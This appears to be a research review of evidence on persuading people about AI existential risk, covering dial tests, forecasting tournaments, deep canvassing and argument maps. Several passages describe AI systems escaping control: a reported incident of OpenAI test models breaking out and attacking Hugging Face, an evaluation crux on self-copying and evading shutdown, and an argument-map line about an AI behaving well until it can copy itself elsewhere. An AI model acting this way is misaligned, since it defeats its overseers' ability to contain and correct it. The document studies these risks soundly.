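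A focus group is too small to measure an effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than any average effect on P(doom) in the studies so far. Recruiters often choose participants to fit a description, such as undecided voters in one state, so the group may not represent anyone else. When participants talk to each other, one person's alarm can affect the others' answers, so 25 answers contain less information than 25 separate interviews would.

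The dial itself does not cause these problems, because researchers can also use dials in controlled experiments. Lawson and colleagues describe one in which some groups heard a sports broadcast with added crowd noise and a control group heard the original.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

Engagious, a research firm, ran two rounds of dial tests on AI risk in the summer of 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

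For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an incident from July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and it horrified many of them. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

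The Hugging Face story might work better because it gives the listener direct evidence to reason from. It supports one step of the argument, that AI systems can do harmful things their makers did not intend and get past the barriers around them. A warning from an executive is useful only to a listener who trusts the executive, and a conservative who suspects the technology industry of wanting hype or favourable regulation has a reason to discount it. The appeal to expert opinion also did worst in the AI Impacts polls.

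The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps, because the immediate damage was limited and a model that can break into one company may be very far from one that could overpower humanity. So the story could reasonably make someone much more worried about AI escaping control while barely changing their P(doom). Engagious' summary does not report these beliefs separately. Believing the story also still requires trust, since most people know about the incident only from OpenAI, Hugging Face and journalists.

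The comparison between the rounds is also confounded, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may by itself have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The summary reports no scores and no number of participants, so readers cannot judge what "sizable" means. OpenAI had disclosed its role on 21 July, a week before the first round, and another few weeks of news coverage may have made the August groups more worried before they arrived.

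The order of the script could also affect the results, since Baggaley warned that following unpopular segments can lower a segment's ratings. Conservatives who disliked hearing about Musk and Altman may have kept their dials low through the next passage, whatever it was about. If so, the story helped partly because it removed the mention of the executives.

Still, the first round suggests that campaigners can't rely on concern about jobs and children turning into concern about catastrophe without further argument. Engagious planned from the start to raise current problems first, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. This was not enough with conservatives until the script included an example of an AI system getting out of control.

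Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. A campaigner who only wants support for safety testing may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of extinction.

### Experiments these results suggest

An experiment could test whether describing the Hugging Face incident persuades people more than quoting executives' warnings. Researchers would write one script about AI risk and vary a single passage. Some participants would read the executives' warnings, others would read about the incident, and a control group would read about something unrelated. A version with warnings from scientists who do not work for AI companies would show whether conservatives reject authority in general or only the executives. To have an 80%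 chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions, the researchers would need roughly 400 people per version, or fewer if they also measured opinions beforehand. They should ask separately whether AI systems could escape human control and whether those systems could then overpower humanity, because the incident should affect the first belief more.

Talks are harder to test, but organisers can do it when more people want to attend than the hall can hold. They can draw lots for the seats and send everyone the same survey a month later. The people who lost the draw would be an almost ideal control group, since they were just as keen to come. The same method would work for a debate, provided the organisers asked for a probability instead of a yes or no and tracked each person's answers.

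The newcomers at Harvard may have changed their views more than the experts because the arguments were new to them. If so, experts should also change their views when they hear an argument they haven't met before. Researchers could test this by giving people a list of arguments in advance, asking which ones they already knew, and then randomly giving each person a familiar or an unfamiliar one. If the experts still did not move, there would have to be another explanation. They might have firmer reasons for their views, or an hour might be too short. Evidence from experts who argued with each other for weeks can help check whether more time makes a difference.

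## Long exchanges between experts who disagree about AI risk

None of the self-described experts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had raised their P(doom) after the hour-long event at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run two much longer exchanges.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. About 170 people took part, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Half were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and half were superforecasters, generalists who had done very well at predicting short-term events. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and later argued with the other group. They typically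 spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

The institute could not simply pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody will know until then who was right, so it also offered money for persuading other participants. According to its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other.

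Critics doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that two months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and was unprepared to explain why it wasn't. Another participant noticed that people posted less as the tournament went on.

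### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these critics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The project ran through April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

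The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts, including one from Google's DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of the disagreement. Between calls, they argued on a forum, where moderators stepped in if the discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the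 project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

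That closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. In odds, the concerned group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' median to about 210 times. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a sixth rise that only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell slightly even though their median rose.

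Even the concerned group's shift owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no reason. People's accounts of why they changed their minds may be wrong, and there was no comparison group of forecasters who followed the same news without talking to the other side. But powerful arguments should have had a larger effect than this, regardless of the news.

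A shortage of time does not convincingly explain why the two groups still disagreed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there was no evidence that they would have agreed after a thousand hours. They had not simply misunderstood each other either, since in a final survey both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists mostly matched.

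A reader who commented on the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, noticed that the sceptics' summaries of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Both groups were multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, but one was calculating the chance of survival and the other the chance of extinction. Two people could agree that long chains are improbable and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about which outcome requires one.

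### Where the two groups differed

The groups agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline estimates. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
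| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of a wider set of disasters within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take centuries more to displace humanity. They also thought that AI systems would be less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing every last person would remain hard, and that society would respond better to the danger.

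Rosenberg and colleagues take the thousand-year forecasts as evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. That is plausible, but the question also broadened the outcomes to include disasters that humanity would survive, such as a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' jump to 30% could come from either the longer period or the broader outcomes.

Many sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

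The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

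The figure is low because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot believe there is more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because that alone would put the average above 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave roughly a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%. So they were open to a large change of mind but thought the evidence for it was very unlikely to appear.

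The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Similarly, conservatives in the Engagious dial tests responded to the Hugging Face incident but not to executives' warnings. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, but this falls short of the METR crux, which also requires that models be able to copy themselves and evade deactivation. The institute could ask the same 11 sceptics whether the incident changed their estimates, to see whether people update as much as they predicted they would.

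### What machine-learning researchers know and read

Most people who build AI systems are neither superforecasters nor safety researchers, and some may never have considered the argument in detail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about what they knew and believed.

Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off) or had only heard the term. Those who knew more about it were less likely to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23).

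Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the ideas to AI researchers should make many of them more concerned. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about the off switch (the square of the −0.30 correlation). The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety, and because these people know the terms and are worried, they would produce some correlation by themselves.

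Experts can also believe an idea without knowing the term for it. Few of them were familiar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Teaching the term to experts who already believe this is unlikely to alarm them much.

Field also tested whether reading an explanation changed experts' concern, and randomly assigned each expert one of four passages. In three of them, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author, summarised fears about alignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid near-term scenario, and Bill Joy warned about several technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention extinction, served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance.

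Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the five-point scale. It therefore can't show that the passages had no effect, or that one works better than another. Experts found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but that is a poor guide to whether it changed their beliefs, as the AI Impacts music argument showed.

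One respondent objected to extending a trend line from past AI progress, and another to "dramatic narrativization" without evidence. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about risk in 2022, had already found a preference for material aimed at machine-learning researchers. Field says such material tends to come from other machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This, too, is a finding about what people like to read, but it suggests that many engineers share the sceptical forecasters' distrust of long theoretical arguments. If an essayist ignores this, they may stop reading before the main point.

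The experts also answered before the past two years of AI progress. At the time, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, but fewer would probably agree now.

### Whether events moved the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) partly tests whether forecasters are simply stubborn, in which case new events should not move them either. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. The panel answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

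Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% gave an answer more than a point higher and 11% more than a point lower.

The superforecasters moved towards the experts, which they had hardly done in the tournament. Events are the most likely cause, since the institute was surveying the panel, not running a debate. But panel members could still read and discuss arguments during those months, and they were answering a different question from the tournament's. A technology can have an enormous impact without killing anyone, and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The survey shows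 that they changed their minds about how important AI will be, but it gives no reason to think that they became more worried about extinction.

They had good reason to revise their views of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, participants had predicted AI scores on three standard tests. Superforecasters had given the scores AI later reached probabilities of 9% in mathematics, 7% in general knowledge and 20% in reading, while experts had given them 21%, 25% and 44%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had been too cautious, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

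People known for their concern about AI also revise their forecasts, and not always towards greater alarm. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their expected dates for human-level AI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, 2026).

### Why the arguments moved so few people

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that forecasters have less reason to be careful when they don't expect to find out whether they were right. When forecasting events in 2100, they may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. In support, the team found that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

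This evidence also fits other explanations. If forecasters disagree mainly about what happens after 2030, their long-range forecasts should differ most even if they reason carefully. People could overestimate others' concern because they spend time mostly with concerned colleagues. Stubbornness alone does not explain why half of the concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates cited political news.

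Differences in background beliefs explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. If both groups decided that an argument doubled the odds of catastrophe, the sceptics' median would go from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group's from 25% to 40%. The gap between them would grow by about 15 points even though they agreed on the argument's strength. To bring a typical sceptic up to 25%, an argument would have to multiply the odds by more than 300.

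A well-known objection to letting such disagreements stand comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann. He proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's estimates and know each other to be rational, cannot go on disagreeing. The other person's estimate is itself evidence, because they may have noticed something. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. One of the most informative cruxes for each group of forecasters was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, so they did care what others thought, but they seem to have trusted their peers' judgment more than their opponents'.

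Another possible explanation is that the participants had already taken the arguments into account. This is convincing for the concerned group, many of whom worked on the subject, and for the sceptics in 2023, who had taken part in the tournament the year before. It is less convincing for the tournament itself, because if Alexander is right that many participants were new to the arguments, they should have shifted their views as the newcomers at Harvard did, unless they barely engaged with the arguments.

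Another possibility is that the case for high risk is weak. One reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the case is not good enough. This argument deserves some weight, but less than the reader gave it. The institute chose these sceptics because they had low estimates after the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Their forecasting records were on short-term questions, and superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress. The sceptics' arguments also did little to change the concerned group's views.

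This outcome is common when experts confront each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists who disagree can often run a new experiment together, but no experiment could settle the forecasters' disagreement about what AI will do by 2100, so they had even less reason to converge.

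## Field experiments with door-to-door canvassing

Deep canvassers have measurably changed attitudes on subjects such as immigration and transgender rights in about ten minutes. By comparison, the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on the case for AI risk and hardly changed their view. But deep canvassers rely more on stories and listening than on argument, so it is unclear whether their method would work for a claim about the future of AI.

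### What happens at the door

A deep canvasser knocks unannounced and asks for a particular voter. The canvasser first asks what the voter thinks about a policy and what considerations they see on each side, then shows interest in the answer and doesn't criticise it, however hostile it is.

The canvasser and the voter then exchange stories. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a script about unauthorised immigrants. The canvasser talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were one, and asked the voter to remember a time when somebody had shown them compassion. The canvasser's questions encouraged the voter to work out and say aloud what these stories implied. After that, the canvasser corrected common misconceptions, argued for a more welcoming policy, and asked whether the conversation had changed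 the voter's mind.

The theory is that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and being persuaded by a stranger can feel like being tricked. Agreeing with someone who hasn't judged you is less embarrassing, and a story contains fewer claims to dispute than an argument.

### The Miami experiment

In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a short conversation could lastingly change opinions on gay marriage. The journal Science retracted their paper after LaCour admitted falsifying some details, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose the problems, then ran an experiment on prejudice against transgender people. In June 2015, 56 canvassers in Miami spoke with 501 voters, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces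 transgender prejudice, study says*.

Broockman and Kalla began by mailing 68,378 registered voters an invitation to take an online survey on many subjects, and 1,825 took it. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and the other half to one about recycling.

The recycling conversation was a placebo that let Broockman and Kalla compare people who answered the door in the treatment group with people who answered in the control group. Fewer than a third of the 1,825 people came to the door, and people who open the door to a stranger may differ from people who don't. If canvassers had visited only the treatment group, the researchers couldn't have known who in the control group would have answered.

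They then emailed these 501 people four more surveys over three months, presented as a continuation of the first. Each survey had dozens of unrelated questions and only a few about transgender people. Voters therefore had little reason to connect the surveys with the canvassers, which removes much of the concern about demand effects.

Compared with the recycling group, the treated group became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. That is more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting after three months. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

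The evidence on policy was weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the groups did not differ in their support for a local law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they registered this reasoning and then added a definition from the sixth week. The treated group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale, or about 6 points out of 100. The gap was 0.40 points right after everyone had watched an attack advertisement, and 0.30 points at three months, but these last two results are statistically significant only by a lenient one-sided test.

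### Conversations without the stories

The Miami experiment could not show which part of the conversation had worked. To find out, Kalla and Broockman ran three more experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, in 2018, canvassers had one of two conversations about unauthorised immigrants, or a one-minute placebo conversation about something else. The full version combined arguments and corrections of misconceptions with an exchange of stories, and the short version left out the stories.

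The table gives effects in standard deviations, averaged over each experiment's follow-up surveys. If the standard deviation is again 25 points, an effect of 0.08 is 2 points on a 100-point scale.

| Conversation | Average minutes | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
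| Immigrants, arguments only | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 10.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, stories by phone | 6.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The argument-only conversations had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two immigration scripts is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). With the stories included, the effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. The experiment took place during the 2018 midterm campaign, when President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The lack of a detectable effect from arguments alone is further evidence against demand effects, since people who only wanted to please the researchers could have done so after either conversation.

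Still, these changes are small. The average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The conversations may therefore have strengthened existing support more than they created new support. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of these conversations to shift public opinion detectably. They say the effect was smaller than in Miami mainly because the later groups were new to the method, which the Miami organisers had practised for years.

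The full immigration script also took more than twice as long as the short one. The extra six minutes might have helped regardless of what was said, perhaps because a stranger who stays to listen seems more sincere. Kalla and Broockman reply that the longer script in their second experiment did no better than the shorter one. But those scripts took 10.5 and 7.7 minutes, and both included a story. A third group that spent 11 minutes on arguments would have been useful, although, as they point out, its result would depend on which arguments the canvassers added.

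Broockman and Kalla's explanation has changed with new evidence. In 2016 they suspected that voters became more sympathetic by remembering a time when others had judged them for being different. Then the video-only conversations worked about as well without asking voters for any story. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports three field studies that separated the kinds of story. Leaving out the prompts for voters to recall a similar experience of their own, or to talk about members of the group, made no difference. Hearing about the experience of someone in the group was enough to reduce prejudice durably. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that the canvasser's personal story is the most important one.

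This weakens the case that deep canvassing works because it is a two-way conversation. If voters mainly need to hear a good story, a film or an essay might have much of the same effect. In a survey experiment from the 2023 work, such stories also reduced prejudice without a canvasser. But even in the video-only condition of the field experiments, a canvasser was at the door, asked for the voter's opinion and discussed the video without judging. None of these field experiments compared such a visit with just sending voters the video, so we can't tell from them how much a live listener adds.

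### Why ordinary canvassing fails

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact and advertising. In the last two months before a general election, a phone call or doorstep visit raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect is zero.

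Bad canvassing doesn't explain this, because the organisation that canvassed for nine of the studies, all of them new, had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In Ohio in 2016, the same organisation's visits around the start of September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. This effect had disappeared by election day, and visits closer to the election had no detectable effect on the Senate race.

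Kalla and Broockman argue that voters in a general election can follow the party label, and that by the last weeks they have already learned from the news whatever else they care to remember. Voters can't rely on party labels in a primary or on a ballot measure, which has none. Contact with voters about ballot measures changed support by 3.2 points on average. Most of those estimates were for mailings, but five estimates for combined phone and doorstep campaigns ranged from 3 to 6.3 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, though the margin of error included zero.

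So deep canvassing and ordinary canvassing differ partly in their task, since a voter can feel warmer towards immigrants and still vote for the same party. The conversations also differ. In the nine new studies, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. This resembles the argument-only conversation about immigrants, which failed too.

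Neither explanation is enough alone. Arguments can work without stories, as they did for ballot measures, and stories sometimes fail, as they did in a doorstep experiment on abortion that Kalla and Broockman mention. Party labels may not be an absolute barrier, because The Assembly reports that deep canvassing also increased support for Joe Biden. Most plausibly, arguments work when people haven't settled their view or haven't heard the arguments before, and a story can sometimes reach people whose view is already settled.

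If so, the failure of arguments about immigration is not a strong reason to expect arguments about AI risk to fail. Americans have heard the case for and against immigration for decades, but AI risk is a newer subject. Although liberals now worry about it more than conservatives do, voters in either party can't yet infer a position from their party label. This makes AI risk more like a ballot measure than a general election. The larger shifts among newcomers at Harvard are also consistent with this explanation. The advantage of arguing about a newer subject will shrink as more people hear the arguments and the parties take sides.

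### Replications on other subjects

Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call in-person deep canvassing "the gold standard for durably changing attitudes on polarizing topics". This reputation comes mostly from one pair of researchers' work on two groups of people, so tests by other teams are important.

*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) tested the method on criminal justice, using a placebo group and two scripts, one that explicitly discussed racism against Black people and one that did not mention race. A week later, both scripts had increased support for reducing the number of people in jail. The effects held up less well after people had seen an opposing message and after six months, and the researchers concluded that deep canvassing "is not a panacea". In Miami, by contrast, the conversation's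 effect had survived an attack advertisement.

Evidence on exchanging stories is also mixed. In *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, a survey experiment about a teachers' union, exchanging stories was not always better than telling one, and both could have mixed effects on policy views. That fits Kalla and Broockman's later finding that voters don't need to contribute their own story.

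The method can work without a human canvasser. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about immigration or smartphones (*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*). The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and five weeks later the treated group was still 2.6 points less prejudiced on a scale from 0 to 100. This is close to what human canvassers achieved on the same subject, but the participants had already agreed to take part in a study, whereas door-to-door canvassers must first get people to answer the door.

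In the transcripts, attitudes changed most when the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. Costello's team did not randomly assign people to these exchanges, so the participants who had them may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. Still, the pattern is consistent with the door-to-door experiments.

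### From prejudice to a forecast

This finding suggests that voters don't need a relevant experience of their own if the canvasser has one to tell. That matters for deep canvassing about AI risk, because few people can connect the risk to their own lives. The harder problem is that no canvasser has lived through an AI catastrophe either. Kalla and Broockman raise a similar doubt about climate change, calling it an open question whether the method would work on that issue.

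Canvassers could tell other true stories about AI. They might have lost work to it, have a friend who became dependent on a chatbot, or have left an AI company because they were afraid of what it was building. But these stories are a different kind of evidence from an immigrant's story. A voter who hears how an immigrant lives learns something about immigrants and may reasonably revise a prejudice, whereas a canvasser's account of lying awake worrying about AI is mainly evidence that the canvasser is worried. The story of the Hugging Face incident is more informative because it is about what AI systems do.

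Non-judgmental listening may also help less in conversations about AI risk, because many people would be ashamed to recognise a prejudice in themselves but not to doubt that AI will cause human extinction. The people most likely to feel accused are those who build AI systems, so the method might work better with an engineer than with a random voter, but no experiment has tested this.

The likely effect therefore depends on the outcome. A good story could plausibly make people more concerned, or more willing to support safety testing, because canvassers have already changed similar attitudes. There is much less reason to expect a personal story to shift a forecast such as P(doom). *When Hearts Meet Minds* supports treating these outcomes separately. It reports three studies of attitudes to refugees with nearly 15,000 Americans, in which hearing a refugee's perspective and reading facts that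 corrected a misperception affected different outcomes, and the effects of the two were additive. A canvasser who wants to change both attitudes and forecasts may need to combine a story with an argument.

Climate and energy are the closest subjects to AI risk on which canvassing has been tested, and the evidence is thin. Neighbours United, a Canadian environmental group, deep canvassed Trail, a small smelting town in British Columbia. According to Future of Good's *Deep canvassing*, more than 40% of citizens increased their support for renewable energy, and the council later voted unanimously to switch to green energy by 2050. But the 40% figure doesn't account for people who became less supportive or would have changed their answer anyway. MECCE's case study *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* reports 1,842 conversations by the group in Trail and a second town. Energy was an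 easier subject than AI risk in one way, because people in a smelting town can talk about their own jobs and energy bills.

No published field experiment appears to have measured how canvassing affects beliefs about AI risk. The closest thing is *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 account by a volunteer who campaigned in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety measures. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of persuasive canvassing since 2020. Over around five shifts, roughly 90% of the voters who stopped to talk had a full conversation about AI, and the volunteer rated four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive. A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and zip code, and the volunteer also judged them at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores.

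This is some evidence that voters will talk about the subject, but it is hardly evidence that talking persuades them. The estimates came from the volunteer, who had no control group and talked mainly with people who had already stopped to read a campaign flyer. The campaign was also for a primary, and the meta-analysis suggests that voters are easier to influence in primaries.

Voters may have been agreeing with a different claim from the one the volunteer meant. The volunteer used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and avoided asking people to worry about extinction more than unemployment. One reader replied that ordinary people take "loss of control" to mean that companies, governments and employers will use AI in ways the public can't influence. Someone could agree enthusiastically with that and still think an AI takeover is science fiction. The volunteer answered that a political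 alliance doesn't require agreement on the probability of doom. That is reasonable for winning an election, but voters' agreement in these conversations is a poor measure of whether they believe in AI risk.

Researchers could use the Miami design to test properly whether adding a canvasser's story makes arguments about AI risk more persuasive. Some voters would hear the arguments alone, others would hear the same arguments with the story, and a placebo group would talk about recycling. The first two conversations should be equally long, so that length could not explain a difference. Follow-up surveys should separately measure concern, policy support, belief that AI could escape human control, and P(doom). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group, or about 900 if the correlation between people's earlier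 and later answers were 0.8. The experiment would therefore need to be roughly as large as the 2018 immigration study, which began with letters to 217,600 voters.

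## Experiments with argument maps and branching explainers

Argument maps and branching explainers break a case into separate claims and objections so that readers can find the exact point they doubt. Both formats rely almost entirely on argument, unlike deep canvassing. Researchers have tested both on subjects other than AI risk, but most experiments with maps have measured how well people reason rather than what they believe.

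### Drawing an argument map

An argument map has a box for each claim and lines showing which claims support or oppose which. *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015) traces the technique to the nineteenth century but says it became popular only in the decade or two before the paper was published, mainly as a teaching tool.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe one set of conventions. The conclusion goes at the top. Reasons go below it under a green bracket labelled "because", and objections under a red bracket labelled "however". A reply is an objection to an objection, so it gets a "however" of its own. A small map of the case for AI risk might look like this:

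- Advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
  - *because*
    - (1) Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people.
    - (2) Some of these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend.
    - (3) People will be unable to stop such a system.
      - *however:* People could switch it off as soon as it misbehaved.
        - *however:* A system that capable could foresee this and behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere.

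The three premises share a bracket because the conclusion needs all of them, so a reader who rejects one has rejected the whole reason. A reason that works independently gets a separate bracket. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that events could start to move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. That argument doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own, so showing that premise 2 is false would not refute it.

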